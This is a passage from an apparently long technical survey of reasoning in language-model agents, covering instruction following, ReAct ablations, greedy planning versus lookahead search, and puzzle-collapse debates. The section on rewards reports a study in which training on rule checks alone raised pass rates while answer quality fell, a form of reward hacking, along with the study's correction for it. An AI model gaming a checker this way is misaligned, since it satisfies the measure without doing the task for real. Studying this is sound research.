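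Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so their fit to Qwen3 is weak evidence for them. But the groups also fit Hunyuan, where reasoning raised scores by 11 to 20 points on the counting rules and lowered them by 5 to 10 on the exact-form rules. Longer answers explain much of the exact-form loss, since more text means more chances to break a rule. Across the Qwen3 models, the loss was 8.5 points overall but only about 2 among pairs of answers of similar length.

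The effect of reasoning also depends on the test. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B both did worse on IFEval with reasoning on. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran the same two models on three tests that also score the content of the answer, and reasoning raised every score. For example, Qwen3-4B went from 30.9% to 41.1% on AdvancedIF. Newer models also show no consistent pattern on exact text operations. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level tasks, Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when given one worked example, and reasoning made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B on four tasks that it had nearly mastered.

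All these 2026 comparisons use open models of modest size. There is less evidence on frontier models, and it is mixed. In Ye and colleagues' test of rules on tool use, one of the two leading models had reasoning on and the other had it off. More reasoning effort also had mixed effects in HANDBOOK.md, a test of agents working under a long rulebook. These results don't support a general claim that stronger reasoners are worse at following instructions.

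### Rewarding the answer and the rules

A third explanation, besides distance and attention, is that training usually rewards reasoning models for correct answers, whether or not they follow the user's rules. Some of Fu and colleagues' training runs fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average mathematics score from 13.6% to 28.4% but lowered its strict pass rate on MathIF from 16.0% to 10.5%.

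In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B-Base with different rewards and got a milder result on MathIF.

| Reward | Answer correct | All rules kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| Correct answers only | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
| Rules only | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |

Here the mathematics reward neither harmed nor improved rule-following. The last column is close to the product of the other two, as would be expected if getting the answer right and following the rules were unrelated. The better of the two trained models did both in only about one response in seven.

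The researchers also sampled 32 replies to each IFEval prompt. After training on mathematics, the average success rate rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts with at least one successful reply fell by 9.8 points. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that appear in the samples, so later training on rules would have fewer prompts to learn from.

Training can instead reward both reasoning and instruction following. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) mixed mathematics and science problems with instructions that carried one to five rules. They used code to check rules where possible and a small trained model to score the rest. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, the pass rate on IFEval rose from 61.7% to 71.7%, while its average on six general reasoning tests stayed at 52.0%. Its scores on two years of the AIME fell by 1.3 and 2.7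 points. These drops are far smaller than those Fu and colleagues found when they restated the rule, so the trade-off between reasoning and instruction following seems to depend a good deal on how the model is trained.

Rewarding a model only for following rules can make its answers worse. Yoon and colleagues found that such training raised the pass rate on IFBench from 27.0% to 44.9%, averaged over five model set-ups, while a judge's rating of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. To correct this, they compare how probable each reply is, given only the request, with the probabilities of two replies from the untrained model, one written with the rules in the prompt and one without. A reply that follows a rule earns a bonus if its probability lies between those of the two reference replies. If it is more probable than both, it earns nothing, because repetitive text can also be highly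 probable. With this reward, the pass rate rose only to 34.6%, but the rating held at 4.6.

### What would separate the explanations

If distance between the rule and the answer is the cause, irrelevant filler between them should do as much harm as reasoning of the same length. Most of the existing evidence is against this explanation. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on the score (between −0.18 and 0.15, depending on the model and test). Senthil Kumar found that longer reasoning went with slightly more success on exact-form rules. The forced "Wait" experiment remains the best evidence for distance, although making a model continue after it has finished might disturb it in other ways.

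Senthil Kumar also studied cases where the model followed an exact-form rule when it answered directly but broke the rule when it reasoned first. The experiment involved copying internal activations from the successful direct run into the failing run, limited to those computed while the model reads the prompt. In 52% of the cases, at least one such copy restored compliance. At that stage there is no reasoning between the rule and the answer, so distance alone is unlikely to explain those failures. However, the copied activations may simply have made the model act as if reasoning were off.

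If longer reasoning makes models miss instructions by diverting their attention, the content of the reasoning should matter more than its length. A chain about the subject should do more harm than an equally long chain about the rules. A more direct test would raise the attention on the rule tokens and leave the text unchanged. Senthil Kumar scored how closely the reasoning dealt with each rule, and for the counting rules this score barely predicted success. The models had often written about a counting rule and then broken it, which counts against simple forgetting.

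Rewards that ignore rules could explain why some trained reasoners follow rules badly, but not the losses caused by prompting a model to reason, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. To test this explanation, researchers could train two copies of one model to reason at the same length, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other for correct answers that also follow the rules. They could then run both with reasoning on and off. If only the first copy breaks more rules when it reasons, the reward is the likely cause. If both do, the problem lies in the reasoning itself.

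## Alternating written thoughts with actions

Most of the models discussed so far reasoned once and then gave one answer. An agent acts many times and can learn things along the way that it could not have known at the start, such as which drawer is empty, so it makes sense for it to reason again between actions. ReAct (2022) turned this idea into a prompting method that many later agents copied. In later experiments, the method's success depended heavily on the worked examples in the prompt. Newer models instead learn during training to reason between actions.

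### Thoughts as extra actions

Let A be the set of actions that an environment accepts, such as "open drawer 1" in a text game. ReAct enlarges this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. An action from A returns an observation, so the next context is c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1}). A thought from L is added to the context but returns no observation, so c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t).

Because L is unlimited, an agent starting from nothing could hardly learn by trial and error which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM-540B, which could already write fluent English, and did not train it further. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt, each a record of a person's thoughts and actions on a similar task. For question answering, the examples had a thought before nearly every action. In longer tasks with many routine actions, thoughts were sparse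 and the model decided when to write one.

ALFWorld, one of their tests, is a text game set in simulated homes. In one game, the task is to put a clean knife on a countertop. PaLM's first thought lists the steps: find a knife, take it, clean it at the sink and put it on a countertop. Its second thought lists places where a knife might be and suggests checking them one by one. The model then visits six cabinets, three drawers and a countertop, leaving closed cabinets and drawers unopened, and sees a knife on the second countertop. It writes that it has found a knife and needs to take it, then takes it. It writes that the next step is the sink, goes there and cleans the knife. After one more thought, it puts the knife on a countertop. The game takes 16 actions and five thoughts.

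Without thoughts, the same model finds the knife sooner, at its second stop. But it then tries to clean the knife at a countertop instead of the sink, and the game returns "Nothing happens". The model walks to another countertop, tries to pick up a second knife while still holding the first, then returns and tries again to clean the first knife, still away from the sink. It keeps repeating these steps.

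Yao and colleagues also tried a version whose thoughts only broke down the goal or restated the current step. In the same game, PaLM wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", but picked up the dirty one and put it on the countertop unwashed. This version's best success rate across all the games was 53%, compared with 71% for full ReAct.

### Results and failures in 2022

The other three tests were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages; Fever, in which the agent judges whether a claim is supported, refuted or impossible to settle; and WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products. For HotpotQA and Fever, the agent had a Wikipedia tool that could fetch the first five sentences of an article or find the next sentence containing a given phrase. The table gives PaLM-540B's success rates.

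| Prompting method | HotpotQA | Fever | ALFWorld (best prompt) | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% | – | – |
| Reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7% | 58.9% | 45% | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% | 71% | 40.0% |

The last two tests have no scores for reasoning alone because an agent can't finish them without acting. They also show the largest gains. The ALFWorld figures come from the best of six prompts for each method, which inflates both scores, but ReAct's worst prompt still scored 48%, above the best acting-only prompt.

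The differences on the question sets were small, and on HotpotQA ReAct did slightly worse than answering directly. Yao and colleagues got better results by combining ReAct with chain-of-thought reasoning. On Fever, they sampled 21 chains of thought and switched to ReAct if fewer than half agreed on an answer, which raised accuracy to 64.6%. On HotpotQA, the best method scored 35.1%. It started with ReAct and fell back on a majority vote among chains of thought if ReAct had not answered within seven steps.

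The researchers read 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method to see why it failed. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of those with ReAct. For example, when asked what year a scientific journal was first published, the model using reasoning alone stated 1916 as fact, but the recorded answer was 1909.

ReAct's most common failure was faulty reasoning, at 47%, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. This category includes runs in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and never broke out, a pattern that Yao and colleagues saw only with ReAct. They suspected the decoding method, which always picked the most probable next token. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. So access to Wikipedia largely replaced one type of error with others. (In nearly 30% of the "wrong" answers from both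 methods, the answer was right but did not match the recorded wording.)

### Moving, emptying and shuffling the thoughts

These comparisons don't show which part of ReAct helped. A worked example with thoughts is longer than one without them, and it also contains a plan and repeats that plan at the right moments. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tried to separate these factors by editing the examples and changing nothing else. The same team's journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), extended the work and revised some of its figures. It tested models newer than PaLM on ALFWorld and WebShop, and the numbers below come from it.

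They made four main changes to the examples.

- **Plan at the front.** They gathered all the thoughts into one at the start, reworded so that it did not reveal where the object was.
- **Placebo.** They replaced the thoughts with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step".
- **Reordering.** They reversed the sentences within each thought, so that "next, I need to take it" came before "now I find a spraybottle".
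- **Other tasks.** They replaced one or both examples with examples of a different type of household task.

The models copied the format of the examples closely, so changing the example thoughts also changed the thoughts the models wrote during their own runs. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld.

| Model | Acting only | ReAct | Plan at front | Placebo | Reordered | One example from another task | Both from another task |
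|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% | 28.3% | 28.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44% | 50.7% | 61.9% | 41% | 42.5% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | – | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 30% | 16.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 36.6% | 30% | 20% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 6.6% |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct's performance depends on how closely the examples resemble the task, not on the placement or content of the thoughts. The claim about resemblance has better support than the claim about the thoughts.

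Many of the gaps are too small to interpret. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, but the GPT-4 models and Claude played only 60. With 60 games per condition, a difference of less than about 17 points could easily be chance. Both of GPT-4's gains with placebo thoughts were smaller than that, as were Claude's losses when the plan moved to the front or the sentences changed order.

Some of the larger gaps are evidence against the conclusion. With placebo thoughts, Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 games to 18, so the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered for that model. GPT-3.5 Instruct also did worse with placebo thoughts, scoring 41%. Its ReAct score was 44.7% in the 2024 version, a gap of less than four points, but the revised score of 50.7% widens the gap to nearly ten.

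Moving the plan to the front clearly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. One published run suggests how thoughts written between actions can do harm. The model had picked up a pencil and only had to put it on a shelf. It wrote that shelf 1 was empty, so it needed another, then rejected shelf 2 because it held a mug, and eventually failed. With the plan at the front, it succeeded. But ALFWorld suits a plan made in advance, because every task of one type requires the same steps and nothing in the house changes unless the agent changes it. If the right next step depends on an observation, such as an error message that points to a particular file, a plan written at the start can't include that step.

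Every model's score drops sharply in the last column, but some of the failures may be due to prompts that didn't show the command the task needed. The prompt for the GPT models showed the game's commands mainly through the examples. In one of the swaps, the task was to put an object somewhere, but both examples were about examining an object under a lamp and probably never used the "put" command. Missing commands can't explain the whole drop, since Claude's prompt had extra instructions on how to write actions and its score collapsed too.

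In a smaller but more convincing experiment, GPT-3.5 Instruct saw examples of putting one object in a place and then had to put two objects there. The examples included every command it needed, and it only had to repeat the procedure, but its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Unrelated examples, however, did little damage as long as the prompt also included a relevant one. With six examples, one for each type of task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 32% and Claude scored 50%.

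The examples also affected how well a model handled failed actions. Every action in the original examples works. When Bhambri and colleagues added two failed actions, each followed by "Nothing happens", the June version of GPT-4 rose from 26.7% to 60%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 27.6% to 43.3%. A model given only examples without failures has no pattern to copy when an action fails, which may partly explain the loops that Yao and colleagues observed.

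The June version of GPT-4 scored 70% with no thoughts but only 26.7% with ReAct, which is the most surprising result in the table. The games were probably not too hard for GPT-4, since an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 had scored 78.4% with ReAct in Yao and colleagues' own tests. Output format may better explain the low ReAct score. GPT-4o scored zero in every ALFWorld condition because it put justifications before its commands. The game could not read this output, and Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more tolerant parser. Prompts full of thoughts may have led GPT-4 to add similar commentary, but Bhambri and colleagues did not report whether it did. No model exceeded 8% on WebShop under any condition, so those results can't distinguish between the explanations.

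The study is good evidence that models from 2023 and early 2024, prompted with a couple of examples, did much of their work by pattern completion. They reproduced the example procedure with new objects and often failed when the procedure had to change. It is weaker evidence about the value of reasoning between actions, because the effect of the thoughts varied from model to model and the scores partly measured whether a model kept to a format. (Whether a written thought determines the next action is a separate question, and answering it requires changing the thoughts during a run.)

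### Training instead of examples

In 2022, Yao and colleagues had already found a way to avoid the need for examples. The smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, did worse on HotpotQA when prompted with ReAct than with any of the other three methods. After the researchers trained them on 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories, ReAct became the best of the four methods. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompted version of the 62-billion-parameter one.

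Developers now train this behaviour into models on a much larger scale. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes "interleaved thinking", in which the model writes reasoning tokens r_t, then action tokens a_t, reads the observation o_t, and reasons again with its earlier reasoning still in the context. Because the model learns this ReAct loop in training, the prompt only needs to describe the task and the tools, and no longer needs two example runs for every type of household chore.

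Models trained to reason do not necessarily alternate their reasoning with actions. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), researchers gave Qwen3 reasoning models hard mathematics problems and a tool for running Python code. Across 400 runs, the models hardly ever called the tool and kept reasoning in text. Their accuracy also dropped sharply when the prompt offered tools, which did not happen with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The researchers fixed this by training the models on examples of tool use and then applying multi-turn reinforcement learning. The resulting model ran code partway through its reasoning and used the output in the next step. It also got better at solving problems without tools.

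A reward based only on the final outcome gives a model little information about which of its tool calls were good. *DeepTool* (2026) adds a reward for precise individual calls. Its training data also contains deliberate disturbances so that the model practises noticing and correcting errors, which the flawless examples in the original ReAct prompts could not teach.

The weakness that Bhambri and colleagues found can't appear in the same form when the prompt contains no worked examples. It could take another form if a trained agent does well only on tasks that resemble its training tasks. Their experiments can't show whether this happens, because all the models they tested relied on examples in the prompt.

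### Removing thoughts from newer agents

Two 2026 studies tested what written reasoning adds when an agent doesn't depend on worked examples. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, used puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

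The system runs DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning off. Five "explorer" agents study the pairs and write down the patterns they find. Five "definer" agents then read these notes, and each writes a Python program for the rule. The harness runs the programs on the known pairs, ranks them by how many pairs they get right, and submits the two best distinct answers. Both kinds of agent have a "think" tool, which accepts text and does nothing else. The agent writes a thought by calling this tool, which is close to a literal version of ReAct's L.

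When Moghe and Chin took the think tool away from the definers, the share of puzzles solved in two attempts fell from 57.50% to 51.75%, a drop of 5.75 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9), or 23 of the 400 puzzles. The interval reflects variation between puzzles but not between repeated runs of the system. Removing the definers' chance to revise a failed program lowered the share by only 0.75 points, which could be random variation.

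The ablation (an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution) left some written reasoning in place. The explorers kept their think tool, and the form definers use to submit their programs still had a field for reasoning. The 5.75 points therefore measure the value of an additional scratchpad. Moghe and Chin say they can't tell whether the benefit came from the extra tokens or from having a private place to write them. A placebo condition like the one Bhambri and colleagues used, with the same number of tokens but no content, would help separate the two.

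The scratchpad also costs money. Removing it cut the average cost per puzzle from $0.25 to $0.17, and the cost per solved puzzle from about $0.43 to $0.33. The trade-off could be different for a model that already reasons before each call, which may have less use for a separate scratchpad. This model has no built-in reasoning, and asking it for a written analysis before the answer raised its accuracy from 15.5% to 30.0% even in a single call with no tools.

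The second study, *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026), also found a loss of accuracy. It tested models that see through a camera in simulated rooms and move with commands such as "RotateLeft 30", which turns the agent 30 degrees to the left. The study tested four skills separately. In perception tasks, the agent describes what it sees. In alignment tasks, it turns until a visible object is at the centre of its view. In navigation tasks, it must get within a metre of an object, and in planning tasks, it must complete a multi-step job without having to control the detailed movements.

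Peng and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with and without reasoning before each action. Reasoning improved the models' overall performance on perception and planning but lowered their success rates on alignment and navigation. The researchers suggest that long reasoning interferes with simple movements a model would otherwise make directly, but they did not test this. Alignment and navigation may also be hard to reason about in words. A sentence can easily record that the fridge must be open before the milk goes in, but the model has to get the angle needed to centre a mug from the image.

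However, reasoning doesn't always prevent precise movement. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored highest of the 15 models in the main comparison on both alignment (64%) and navigation (63%). GPT-4o, which answers directly, scored 8% and 50%. Models differ in much more than reasoning, so this comparison doesn't refute the one within each model, but it does suggest that the loss is not inevitable. A harness could also turn reasoning on when the agent chooses its next sub-task and off while it makes small turns. Peng and colleagues compared only reasoning before every action with no reasoning at all, so their results don't show whether such a mix would keep the gains in planning without the losses in movement.

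## Planning ahead compared with choosing the next plausible step

An agent can reason before every action without thinking beyond that action. In the knife game, PaLM's first thought planned the whole task, but a thought can also just justify whichever move looks best. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that agents fail at long tasks because step-by-step reasoning amounts to picking the best-looking next move. They support this with three proofs and a set of experiments, but all of these rest on an assumption about how models choose actions that may not hold for reasoning models.

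### The greedy rule

Suppose an agent in state s can take any action a from a set A(s). The action leads to a new state T(s, a), and r̂(s, a, T(s, a)) is the score for that step. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest immediate score:

π_greedy(s) = argmax r̂(s, a, T(s, a)), over the actions a in A(s).

The value of a whole run is the sum of its step scores, so the rule ignores anything an action makes possible or impossible later. For example, an agent might have to organise a workshop by choosing a date and then a room.

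| Date | Score for the date | Score for the best room free that day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Tuesday | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Wednesday | 4 | 9 | 13 |

A greedy agent chooses Monday and ends with a score of 9. Beam search keeps several partial plans, ranked by their scores so far. With a beam of two, it keeps Monday and Tuesday, drops Wednesday before it has looked at any rooms, and ends with 10. An agent that looks one step ahead adds the room's score before it chooses the date, so it picks Wednesday and gets 13. A beam of three would also have found Wednesday, but one more date scoring above 4 would make it drop Wednesday again.

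Wang and colleagues prove general versions of these results. They replace r̂ with any step-by-step score û(s, a), such as the model's estimate of how plausible an action is. This score need not match the true reward.

1. If û prefers action a to action b in some state, then for any task of at least two steps and any M > 0, there is an environment where the greedy policy earns 0 and the best policy earns at least M.
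2. For any beam width B, there is an environment where beam search earns 0 and the best path earns M. The proof uses B + 1 decoy actions that all score higher than the good one, so the beam has no place left for it.
3. There are environments where every policy that relies only on û earns 0, but a policy that simulates one step beyond each action earns the maximum.

The proofs are short and correct, but they concern the worst case, in which the environment is designed to defeat a given score. The same trick works against agents that look further ahead. Wang and colleagues show that an agent that counts only the next k rewards can lose R_max · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ in a task of H steps, where R_max is the largest reward for one step. In a 13-step task, an agent that counts two rewards ahead can miss four rewards of that size. The proofs don't show how often real tasks contain such traps, or that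 a model's own preferences are short-sighted. If û equaled the true long-run value of each action, the greedy choice would be the best one.

### Traps in a graph, and FLARE

Wang and colleagues tested how often agents fall into traps, using questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts. The agent starts at something named in the question and follows links to the answer, usually within four links. Every question came with a small graph containing at least one valid path. The default model was LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The researchers changed only the rule for choosing the next link and kept the model, agent design and scoring fixed.

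They defined a trap as a first move that scores near the top but puts the answer out of reach or makes the path to it much longer. The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

| Rule for choosing | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
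| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into more traps than the greedy rule but answered more questions correctly, so the trap rate doesn't fully determine accuracy.

The researchers also forced the agent's first action. All the strategies they compared did about equally well after a correct first action, which is good evidence that the first action causes most of the difference between them in these short tasks. They all failed after a forced trap, but this result is less informative because many traps make the answer unreachable by definition.

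FLARE, their own method, simulates outcomes before it commits to an action. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from game-playing programs. Before each real step, the language model proposes up to eight actions, and the software simulates 16 continuations, each up to three steps deep. At each point in a simulation, it follows the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)).

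Q is the average result of earlier simulations that used this action, and the N terms count visits to the state and to the action. The square root term favours actions the search has rarely tried. The model then compares the simulated paths and scores each one as a whole, and that score counts toward every action on the path. FLARE takes whichever first action has the best average, then plans again from the new state.

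On CWQ, the set with the lowest scores, accuracy rose from 59.8% with greedy choice to 71.8% with FLARE, averaged over four models and two agent designs. In one of these designs, LLaMA 8B with FLARE scored 85.6% on WebQSP, compared with 78.3% for GPT-4o choosing greedily. Planning ahead is easier on the graph than in most agent work because the software can try a link and come back, whereas an agent about to send an email has to predict the reply.

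### Whether reasoning models choose greedily

In these experiments, the researchers made the greedy agent pick the link with the highest score. The results show that greedy choice works badly, but they don't show that a model left to reason would choose this way. A reasoning model can note in its chain of thought that Monday leaves only a poor room, then go back and try Wednesday, but none of the four models in the graph tests was a reasoning model.

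The closest test of the claim that models can't plan by reasoning is on ALFWorld, a household game. ReAct succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, ReAct with FLARE in 77.8%, and a policy trained through reinforcement learning to think before acting in 77.4%. With 200 tasks per method, the gap between the last two is less than one task. Wang and colleagues credit the trained policy with partial lookahead, which weakens the claim. They did not run a direct test, which would give a reasoning model the same graphs and count how often it chose a trap.

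### Scoring the plan apart from its execution

An agent can fail a task because its plan was bad or because it carried out a good plan badly. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores only the plan. Its 4,209 cases come from 22 fields of work and fall into five settings. In the larger of the two basic settings, the model writes a complete plan with every tool call before taking any action. In the other, it sees a partly finished run, including the tool results, and gives the next one to three actions. The remaining three settings add irrelevant tools, break a tool the agent needs, or make the task impossible.

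A language model judges whether each plan would work and sorts its errors into six types: misunderstanding the goal, leaving the task incomplete, violating a constraint, using faulty logic, misusing a tool, and inventing facts. The table gives results for six of the 12 models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Whole plan correct | Next actions correct | Replaced a broken tool | Declined when rules conflicted | Declined when information was missing |
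|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 76.3% | 80% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 78.0% | 65% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 72% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 60.2% | 77.7% | 72% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 42.3% | 78% | 39% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4% | 38.8% | 37.7% | 69% | 35% |

Every model did better on the next actions than on whole plans. Sun and colleagues found the same gap when they built both kinds of task from the same 300 samples. The gap fits the greedy argument but is weak evidence for it, because a long plan has more places to go wrong. The gap is also small for GPT-5, at about three points.

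When writing whole plans, 11 of the 12 models most often erred by violating a constraint, so much of what the benchmark counts as bad planning is a failure to follow instructions. When choosing the next action, every model's most common error was faulty logic. Irrelevant tools also lowered scores more on whole plans, where GPT-5 fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, than on next actions, where it fell from 85.3% to 78.7%.

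Sun and colleagues then tested whether better plans lead to better results. Three models carried out 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in three ways: directly, after writing a plan, and after revising that plan in response to criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o's average reward was 0.54 without a plan, 0.56 with one and 0.63 with a revised one. Revision raised its share of correct plans from 35.0% to 65.5%, a much larger gain than the one in reward. Because the criticism came from a stronger planner than any of the three models, the gains don't show what a model can achieve by checking its own plan.

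### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A plan can also fail because the model can't carry it out by hand for long enough. This possibility was central to an argument that began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two groups of n checkers swap sides along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of people under rules about who may be left together, and in Blocks World, the player restacks blocks. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move meant failure.

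On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as their reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and accuracy fell to zero for both on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that the models have trouble executing steps as well as finding them. This conclusion is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, but the algorithm supplied for Checker Jumping tries possible moves one after another and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search.

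The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said he intended it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes, but some of its objections still deserve an answer.

One objection was right, because River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the original experiments counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version. They pointed out that the models mostly collapse at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves and the first error can come at the fourth move.

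Lawsen also argued that the models run into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. The collapse came well before that, so Lawsen suggested that models stop before reaching the limit, and quoted one model's output that gave the reason as "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't explain most of the failures if the reported error positions are typical. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, whereas an answer that only stopped early would have no wrong moves before that point.

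Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have reproduced it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they had excluded tools on purpose, to measure what models can work out themselves. An agent with a code tool would normally write the program, so for agents, Shojaee and colleagues' result matters most on tasks that no program can do. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, sided with Apple but acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

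In its reasoning traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote out several wrong solutions to medium puzzles before it reached a correct one. This is a kind of search that the greedy rule leaves out. On large puzzles, it often settled on an early wrong solution and did not recover, much like the greedy agents in the graph.

### What later models showed

The collapse still occurs in newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply on larger ones, often by more than 50%. They treat an abrupt drop as a sign that a model relies on shortcuts instead of an algorithm. A simpler explanation is that small random errors accumulate over longer solutions. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length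 of the Tower of Hanoi solution, so a model that got every move right 99.9% of the time would succeed in 77% of runs with eight disks and 2% with twelve. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with shuffled labels to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy fell along the curve that accumulating random errors would produce.

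If small errors are the problem, checking each move should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gave every move to a separate model call and repeated the call until one answer was several votes ahead of the others. This method solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that the same approach works less well on Checker Jumping. They put the best strategy in the prompt, so the models didn't have to find a plan. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. Voting can't fix an error that most of the votes share. When the models made an error, they had usually chosen a correct move but miscopied the board. o4-mini tended to drop a checker from a long row of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

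Their remedy was a form of lookahead. When the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and the software counts votes from these longer predictions. With 13 checkers on each side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76%. Unlike FLARE, this lookahead doesn't compare the consequences of different actions. It helps partly because the model is more likely to get a hard step right when it starts slightly earlier. On its hardest step in the 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

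## Whether the written reasoning determines the action

In the Checker Jumping tests, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 often chose a correct move and then miscopied the board. An agent's action can also fail to match its reasoning. But suppose the calendar agent writes that 14:30 suits both Ana and Ben, then books 14:30. The record of the run shows whether the reasoning is correct and whether the action agrees with it, but not whether the agent would have booked 15:00 if the reasoning had named 15:00. Testing that requires changing the reasoning and seeing whether the booking changes too.

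### Knowing the right action and taking another

Researchers speak of a knowing–doing gap when a model works out the right action and then takes a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it in Google's Gemma2 27B with a simple game. The model has 50 presses on a set of coloured buttons. Each button pays a random amount around an average that the player doesn't know, so the player has to divide the presses between trying new buttons and returning to good ones. A standard algorithm for this problem, UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"), gives each button a score:

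average reward so far + α√(log t / N).

Here t is the current step, N is how many times the player has pressed the button, and α sets the size of the bonus for rarely pressed buttons. An untried button has an infinite score, so UCB presses every button once before it repeats any. In one example with five buttons, green has the highest score of the three already tried, but UCB presses yellow because it is still untried.

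The researchers instructed the model to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the top score to the right button. The paper reports that 87% of the reasoning was correct, although its breakdown adds up to 90%. In that breakdown, the model pressed the right button in only 24% of the steps where its reasoning was correct. In 64% of those steps, it made the greedy choice, the best button it had already tried.

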